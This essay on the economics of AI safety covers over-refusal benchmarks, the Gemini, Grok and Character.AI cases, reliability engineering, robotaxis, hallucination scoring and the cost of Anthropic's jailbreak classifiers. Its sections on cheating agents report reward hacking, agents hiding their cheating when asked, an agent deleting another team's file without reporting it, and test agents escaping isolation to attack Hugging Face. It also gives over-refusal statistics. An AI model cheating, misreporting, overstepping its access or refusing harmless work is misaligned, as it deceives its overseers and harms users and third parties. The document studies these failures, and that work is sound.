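Suppose that c is $1 and that a harmful answer does $99 of damage. If the company bears all of the damage, it should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the company bears only $4 and the other $95 falls on strangers, the most profitable threshold rises to 20%. The company would knowingly answer requests with a 15% chance of doing $99 of damage, because keeping its customers happy saves it more than its expected share of the damage.

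Over-refusal is a model's habit of declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers measure it with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

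*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) is much larger. It has about 80,000 harmless prompts, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests. It also has a subset of about 1,000 of these that were especially likely to provoke refusals, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. The ranking of models by how often they refused toxic prompts had a correlation of close to 0.9 with their ranking by how often they refused safe ones, so the safer models of the time mostly refused more harmless prompts too.

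Developers have since become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused well under 1% of harmless requests in the company's own tests. That rate isn't comparable with the XSTest result, because Röttger and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to confuse models. Neither number measures lost customers, which depend on what people do after a refusal. Someone who rephrases the question and gets an answer costs the company almost nothing.

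### Gemini's images of people

In 2024 Google damaged a product with an adjustment meant to avoid offense. Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training data, for example by drawing almost every doctor as a white man, so Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. Gemini also did this when users asked for German soldiers in 1943 or the founders of the United States, which made the images historically inaccurate. It also refused some harmless requests. On February 22, three weeks after launching the feature, Google suspended the generation of images of people.

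Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said that the tuning had failed to account for cases where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on the Monday after the suspension, cutting its market value by around $90 billion, but by the end of April the company was worth over $2 trillion, more than ever before. A better measure of the damage is that paying subscribers could not create images of people again until late August, while competitors kept offering the feature.

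The adjustment was meant to help both customers and people harmed by stereotypes. Someone in Lagos who asks for a picture of a family, for example, may not want a white family. But Google mistakenly applied the same correction to requests that already specified who should be in the picture, which helped neither group. More testing before launch would probably have caught this, so the episode is better evidence that careless safety work is costly than that customers dislike safety.

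### Grok and the people in the photographs

Musk's AI company xAI made the opposite mistake. Around the start of 2026, users of X found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

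Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. The European Commission and California's attorney general opened their own investigations the same month. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over sexualized images of her.

X first responded with a warning from its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office complained that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. Several days later, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing.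 But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still available on the Grok platform.

Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. If eMarketer's forecast for 2025 was about right, 10% of X's ad revenue alone would be around $226 million. But regulators are slow. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom warned at the same time that it still had serious concerns about how X removes illegal hate and terrorist content. A company deciding whether to hold back a popular feature will give less weight to a penalty that may come years later or not at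 all.

Usage figures could not show whether the scandal cost xAI money, because they would combine people who left in disgust with people who came for the images. A stricter filter would mainly have benefited third parties. The customers making the requests got what they asked for and, like Hay and Spier's insolvent users, had no reason to want a safer product. Charging for the image tools did not change this, but it meant that some of the people making the requests were now paying X.

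### Character.AI's teenage users

Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, restricted some of its customers to protect them. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that its chatbots sent children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

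In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day. They would keep access to other features, such as story creation. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a complaint against the company that it lacked parental controls and adequate content filtering.

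The decision looked expensive because more than 6 million people were using the platform every day, for an average of 70 to 80 minutes, and the company described young people as its core audience. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that "if it means some users churn, then some users churn". Anand denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing and pointed to research on the possible long-term effects of talking to chatbots. Anand also wanted a law that would bind competitors, because teenagers might otherwise move to platforms that took less care. The browser experiment gives this worry some support, since people who saw less toxicity on Facebook and YouTube spent more time elsewhere.

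Character.AI's revenue rose despite the restrictions, reaching a monthly record of $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after they took effect. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and the figures here come from the unusually detailed accounts that its new chief executive gave to the court, described in Rijo (2026), *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Monthly subscription revenue grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Monthly advertising revenue, which the company introduced in mid-2025, grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026.

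The restrictions may still have cost the company money. It was also spending more on marketing, and it added in-app purchases in early 2026, so rising revenue from adults could have hidden a loss from teenagers. The number of users may well have fallen. The company told the court that it had about 12 million monthly active users, while press reports in 2025 put the number at about 20 million. But the court filing doesn't make clear whether the company counted users before or after the restrictions, and the new ads and a switch to cheaper models may also have driven people away.

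The restrictions may even have saved money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on compute in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. With 12 million users, that is 58 cents per user per month, against revenue of 44 cents per user in the company's best month. The company was losing money on the average user before it paid any salaries, and it probably lost more on teenagers, because they are less likely to subscribe.

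As a very rough estimate, suppose minors would account for a tenth of all use if the company let them back in. That was their share of US accounts, according to figures from state attorneys general cited in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Serving them would cost about $0.8 million a month in compute and bring in about $0.3 million from ads. This estimate leaves out teenagers who would have become paying adults, and the value of a large audience when a company needs to raise money.

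Restricting teenagers too late does not seem to fully explain the bankruptcy. Legal costs contributed, but the company's filings indicate that the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month. The lawsuits may have done more harm by deterring investors, as Rijo suggests, because a company losing money this quickly needs new funding to survive. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026, the winning bid for the platform was just over $32 million, and Disney bid a further $20 million for assets including a license to some of its intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

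Most of the customers the restrictions were meant to protect didn't want them, much as users had liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Many of their parents did want protection, but most of those parents didn't choose the app. If Character.AI had restricted teenagers in 2023, it might have avoided most of the lawsuits and kept its investors. But growth had attracted those investors, and young people were the core of the audience.

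## When does reliability engineering pay?

Reliability engineering makes a system fail less often and limits the damage when it does fail. Customers buy it more readily than other kinds of safety because they usually suffer from the failures themselves. A company that loses a morning of work when its email stops working will pay a supplier who can prevent that. It will pay much less for improvements it can't notice, or for preventing failures that would hurt somebody else.

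### The error budget

Google uses an error budget to decide how reliable to make each service. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), advises teams to make each service as reliable as it needs to be and then work on other things. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully each quarter. The other 0.1% is the error budget. As long as some of it remains, developers can keep releasing new features, which tend to cause failures. If they use it up, releases stop for a while, and the company puts more work into testing and resilience.

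Each extra nine in an availability target cuts both the permitted downtime and the value of the next improvement by a factor of ten. In Google's example, a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of requests, or $900. The table extends the calculation to other targets.

| Availability target | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month | Revenue gained over the row above |
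|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | – |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | $900 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | $90 |

Meanwhile, one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. Even the $90 may be too high an estimate, because customers also experience failures that Google doesn't cause. The company measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so a service that fails less often than that looks perfect to most people. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* concludes that 100% reliability is the wrong target for basically everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

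The right availability target depends on the customers. Google might promise businesses 99.9% availability for a typical service, in a contract with penalties, and set a stricter target internally. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target, because a young consumer site gained more from new features than from higher availability.

An error budget is also a rare example of a company agreeing in advance to halt releases. Developers accept this because the rule protects a product they want to sell, and because they can see how much of the budget is left. The rule works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

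But an error budget counts all failures equally, and some are much worse than others. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The second failure might affect far fewer requests, but Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers fixed it. An error budget is a good way to manage small, frequent failures, but it is very little help with a disaster that has never happened, because there is no failure rate to measure.

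### Nuclear plants and the cost of an outage

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because a small safety problem can stop a plant from earning anything. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Regulators had let the utilities charge customers enough to cover their costs, but the new owners earned only what their electricity sold for on the wholesale market. Some policymakers worried that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

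*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the plants that changed hands with changes over the same years at those that didn't. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of national trends and fixed differences between the two groups, but it could still mislead if the plants that changed hands had been about to improve anyway.

Safety improved after the sales. Hausman (2014), summarizing the research for a London School of Economics blog, reported fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower radiation exposure for workers, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Electricity generation also rose by about 10 percentage points. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, attributed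 this gain mainly to fewer and shorter outages and valued it at about $2.5 billion a year.

Outages explain how profit and safety could improve together. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses most of the revenue from every hour it stands idle. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour and saves $8 of that in running costs, including fuel, when it stops. A shutdown then costs the owner about $770,000 a day, or $23 million a month, before any repairs. Maintenance that prevents one month-long shutdown every ten years is worth $2.3 million a year, even to an owner who doesn't care about public safety.

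The improvement in safety may have been smaller than Hausman found. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in research on initiating events. They then estimated a much smaller effect of the sales, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, owners ran their reactors more, with no clear sign of the decline in safety that policymakers had feared.

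Hausman cautioned against concluding that markets can replace regulation. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, and owners have too little reason to prevent one because the law limits their liability. The profit motive also encourages safety partly because a strict regulator can shut down a plant it considers unsafe. Without that threat, an owner could keep selling power from a dangerous reactor until something broke. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less to lose from an outage and may skip repairs.

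### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxi companies also have to satisfy a regulator that can stop them from operating. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company soon halted its driverless service nationwide.

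The fines were trivial compared with the cost of losing permission to operate. Federal and California authorities fined Cruise about $2.1 million in total, including $500,000 in a criminal case in which the company admitted submitting a false report. Cruise lost well over $2 billion in 2023 and had almost no way to earn it back. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM had spent most of that money before the collision, so the total doesn't measure what the collision cost.

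Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, kept its permits and grew from about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it operated in six US metropolitan areas. That month it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. It planned to launch in more than 20 further cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, and aimed to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year.

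Waymo's safety record is unusually well documented. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but crashes are harder to hide than most software failures because companies have to report them.

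Preventing crashes saves little money directly, and the larger return is permission to keep operating. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles, compared with the 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. If a property claim costs $6,000 and an injury claim $30,000, the difference is worth about 4.5 cents a mile, which would not pay for the sensors, let alone the research.

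Passengers may also be paying for safety, though it is hard to separate this from the other things they like about the cars. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a ride in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43 with Waymo, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Some people will pay more to avoid riding with a stranger, and some just want to try a driverless car.

Several other differences between the two companies make this a poor experiment. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and Alphabet could afford to wait longer than GM, which also had to pay for a switch to electric cars. Cruise was expanding very quickly. It also misled its regulators, and might have recovered much sooner if it hadn't. Its average safety record had looked good in 2023, when it reported about 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo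 has had embarrassing failures too. In December 2025 it issued a software recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, but it kept carrying passengers.

It is also too early to say that Waymo's safety work has paid for itself. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits, but the group of smaller businesses that includes it lost $4.4 billion in 2024. There is better evidence that one badly handled failure can destroy a robotaxi business, as happened at Cruise, than that a safe robotaxi business can make money.

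### When AI agents cheat

AI agents carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and small failures add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step the figure is 90%, and at 99.99% it is 99%. Customers will therefore notice a tenfold drop in an agent's error rate, even if they would never notice the same drop in their email service.

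Some failures come from cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Developers train agents to write code by giving them problems, running automatic tests on their answers and rewarding the answers that pass. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests try it on five lists. An agent can pass by writing a program that recognizes those five lists and prints the expected results. This earns the same reward as a real solution, so training makes the behavior more likely.

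Catching some of the cheats may not be enough to stop this. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem passes 40% of the time, an undetected cheat passes 95% of the time, and a cheat caught by a monitor earns nothing. Training will favor cheating unless the monitor catches at least about 58% of cheats. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the monitor has to catch about 95%. By this reasoning, agents should cheat most on the tasks they are worst at, and a more capable model should cheat less even if its developer has done no extra safety work.

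Users who pay for a sorting program want one that sorts any list, so they object when a model writes one that only passes the tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raised pass rates on 23 cybersecurity tasks for Dreadnode, a company that sells AI security products. On average, 22 models appeared to complete 41.5% of the tasks but completed only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read files containing the answers. A customer who chose a model by its pass rate would be paying for a lot of work that the model can't do.

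The cheapest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. Kouremetis tried this. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the new instructions.

Customers who run many agents together also have the problem that agents copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. Customers would be better off if the developer trained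 the model not to cheat in the first place.

Developers have made progress on this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, became notorious among programmers for writing code that did little beyond passing the tests. Anthropic reported that its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 2.1% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, for example claiming to have finished work it hadn't done, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3. Both companies measured their own products and had an incentive to advertise the improvement.

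The security startup Gray Swan launched an outside measurement, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

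| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain a gap between 1% and 50%. Models from the same company also differ a lot, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating when they work on it, or at least that cheating falls as their models improve. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks.

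### Do buyers choose the agents that cheat less?

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker is only a few days old, so it can't have affected sales yet. Customers could still have learned from experience which agents cheat. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell a lot to businesses. But these companies also make some of the most capable models, and that alone would explain their sales.

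Claude 3.7 Sonnet is evidence that buyers will put up with a lot of cheating. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $3 billion at the end of May, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its leading model for most of that time. Programmers complained about the cheating but kept paying, presumably because the model was still more useful than the alternatives. Revenue continued to grow after Anthropic released models that cheated less. It might have grown more slowly without the improvement, but no developer seems to have tested this by randomly assigning customers to one of two versions of a model and comparing renewal rates.

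Customers can only punish the cheating they notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labeled 43% of them as overeagerness, such as making unrequested changes, 17% as destructive actions, and only 6% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and satisfied users seldom post, but the proportions make sense because a deleted folder is easier to notice than a program that works only on the tests, which may look fine for months.

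Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable way to find out. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and warned that it may have missed some cases.

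Most of the complaints also describe little harm. The classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of them, significant in 17% and severe in 3%. A customer who loses ten minutes to an agent's mistake has a reason to prefer a better agent, but not to pay much more for it. Preventing the severe cases is worth far more, but few customers will have experienced one when they choose a model.

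Sometimes an AI failure harms someone who isn't a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal. No user had asked for this. OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent a repeat, including embarrassment and the wasted test, and a developer that uses agents for research wants honest results from them. But customers comparing coding agents would have no particular reason to pay for better containment of OpenAI's internal tests.

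### A model that admits ignorance

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Training a model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong can reduce hallucination. But unlike a coding agent that stops cheating, a model that says "I don't know" more often can look less capable, both on benchmarks and to users.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the influential benchmarks the paper reviews, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

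In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, two models can each answer 600 without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 400. The second guesses and gets 40 of them right.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Guesses | 640 | 360 | 0 | 640 | −440 |

On the usual scoring, the model that made 360 things up wins. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If the model has a probability p of being right and loses k points for an error, the expected score from answering is

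p − (1 − p)k

The expected score from answering is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). For a model to answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.2 points when the model is 80% sure and −0.2 when it is 70% sure. The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

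OpenAI published an example alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini gave 24% correct answers and 75% wrong ones, and declined to answer 1% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 22% correct and 26% wrong, and declined 52% of the time. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the older model first, even though it made almost three times as many errors. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the newer model would score much higher than the older one, but both would score below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

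Changing the benchmarks would help only if customers also wanted more cautious models. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that many users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Developers who train on human preferences may run into the same problem earlier. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, and that a reward model that gives higher scores to confident, long responses will push a model toward detailed fabrications. Similarly, the GPT-4o update was popular in testing because people liked hearing that they were right.

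There is some evidence that an AI tool helps users more when it expresses doubt, even though they trust it less. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but their answers were more accurate. A company that chose between versions based on user trust would have picked the one without these phrases, which led to less accurate answers.

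How much caution a customer wants should depend on what an error costs them. In commercial terms, the penalty k is the cost of a wrong answer divided by the value of a right one. Somebody settling an argument about a film loses very little from a wrong answer, so k might be 0.1, and a guess is worthwhile if it has more than a 9% chance of being right. For a lawyer who would have to explain an invented case to a judge, k might be 50, and the model should answer only if it has at least a 98% chance of being right. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after a researcher found that the report cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte had used a language model for some of the work. A firm in that position has a strong reason to pay for a model that leaves gaps instead of guessing.

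Most models have been closer to what the film fan prefers. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a factual benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer, and only a handful of the leading models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest because it answered the most questions correctly, at 53%. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. This evidently did not put customers off, although many may never have checked.

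A developer could try to serve both kinds of customer by letting each choose how sure the model must be before it answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, published in November 2026, tests whether open language models can follow such an instruction. Some prompts tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, others tell it never to abstain, and others ask it to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know. As the title suggests, a model can abstain more often without following the confidence threshold the customer chose. The lawyer would then get fewer answers and still have to check every one.

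## What do jailbreak defenses cost, and whom do they protect?

Anthropic's main defense against jailbreaks added about 24% to the cost of running a model in early 2025. A year later, its successor added about 1%, so the cost of compute is no longer a serious objection to screening for misuse. The bigger commercial problem is that screening mostly protects people who don't pay for it, such as the potential victims of a chemical attack. Businesses do pay for a closely related defense, which stops their own AI agents from obeying instructions planted by outsiders.

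### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a second line of defense for Anthropic's Claude models. It focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong. A jailbreak that gives a good answer 60% of the time would get someone through ten independent steps only about 0.6% of the time.

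The method starts with a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes many requests and answers in every category, and the researchers have models translate and rephrase them for variety. They use this synthetic data to train two safeguard classifiers. One screens the user's request. The other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and stops it if the estimated chance that the full answer will be harmful rises above a threshold. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

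Anthropic could not have sold the first prototype of its jailbreak defense, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, nearly all of it presumably harmless. The prototype did hold up under testing. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

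An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. On automated tests, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this rise was not statistically significant.

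The refusal figure is low partly because this version screened only for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to classifiers that also screened for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, those classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. These rates are averages across all traffic, and false positives were more common on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would have been wrongly refused far more often than a novelist.

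In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system. It withstood the attacks for five days. Then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of the four did so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

### How the price fell

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss attacks that were apparent only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced its two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. Testers then found serious vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate, but screening took 50% more compute.

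To reduce the cost, the researchers split the screening into two stages. A cheap check runs on everything, and a more expensive one runs only on what the first check flags. The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity. Claude computes many numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful. It averages this over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. Since Claude has to compute the numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000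 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

Let C₁ be the cost of the first stage, C₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. A share 1 − e of exchanges costs C₁, and a share e costs C₁ + C₂, so the expected cost per exchange is

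(1 − e)C₁ + e(C₁ + C₂) = C₁ + eC₂

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems. The table sets the cost of the first, their own rebuild of the 2025 design, at 100.

| System | Compute cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
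| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

In the third system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If C₂ is the cost of the second stage, then C₂/3 + 0.1C₂ = 27.8, so the second stage cost about 64 and the first about 21. In the final system, the first stage is a probe that costs practically nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the expected cost is 0.055 × 64, or 3.5, as in the table. Of the 24 points saved, 21 come from replacing the small language model with the probe and only 3 from escalating less traffic.

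When the first stage adds no compute, the total compute overhead is proportional to the share of exchanges escalated for closer examination. If Anthropic escalated twice as many, its overhead would rise only from about 1% to about 2%. Compute therefore no longer limits how much a developer can screen, though wrongful refusals probably do.

### Reconciling the figures

The 40-fold saving the researchers claim for the final system is relative to the most expensive system in the table, since 150 divided by 3.5 is about 43. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the rebuilt 2025 design.

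The 1% figure has a different baseline, the compute needed to run the model itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to that compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This roughly agrees with the table, because 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. But the percentage depends on the model's size. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Opus 4 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the same screening might add several percent to the cost of running Sonnet.

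The 0.05% figure is the share of requests that the system flagged for refusal, not a measure of compute. It comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real requests without blocking them. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that design is about a third, and two of the system's predecessors refused slightly less than it did. The system saves a lot of compute by any comparison but improves refusals only modestly.

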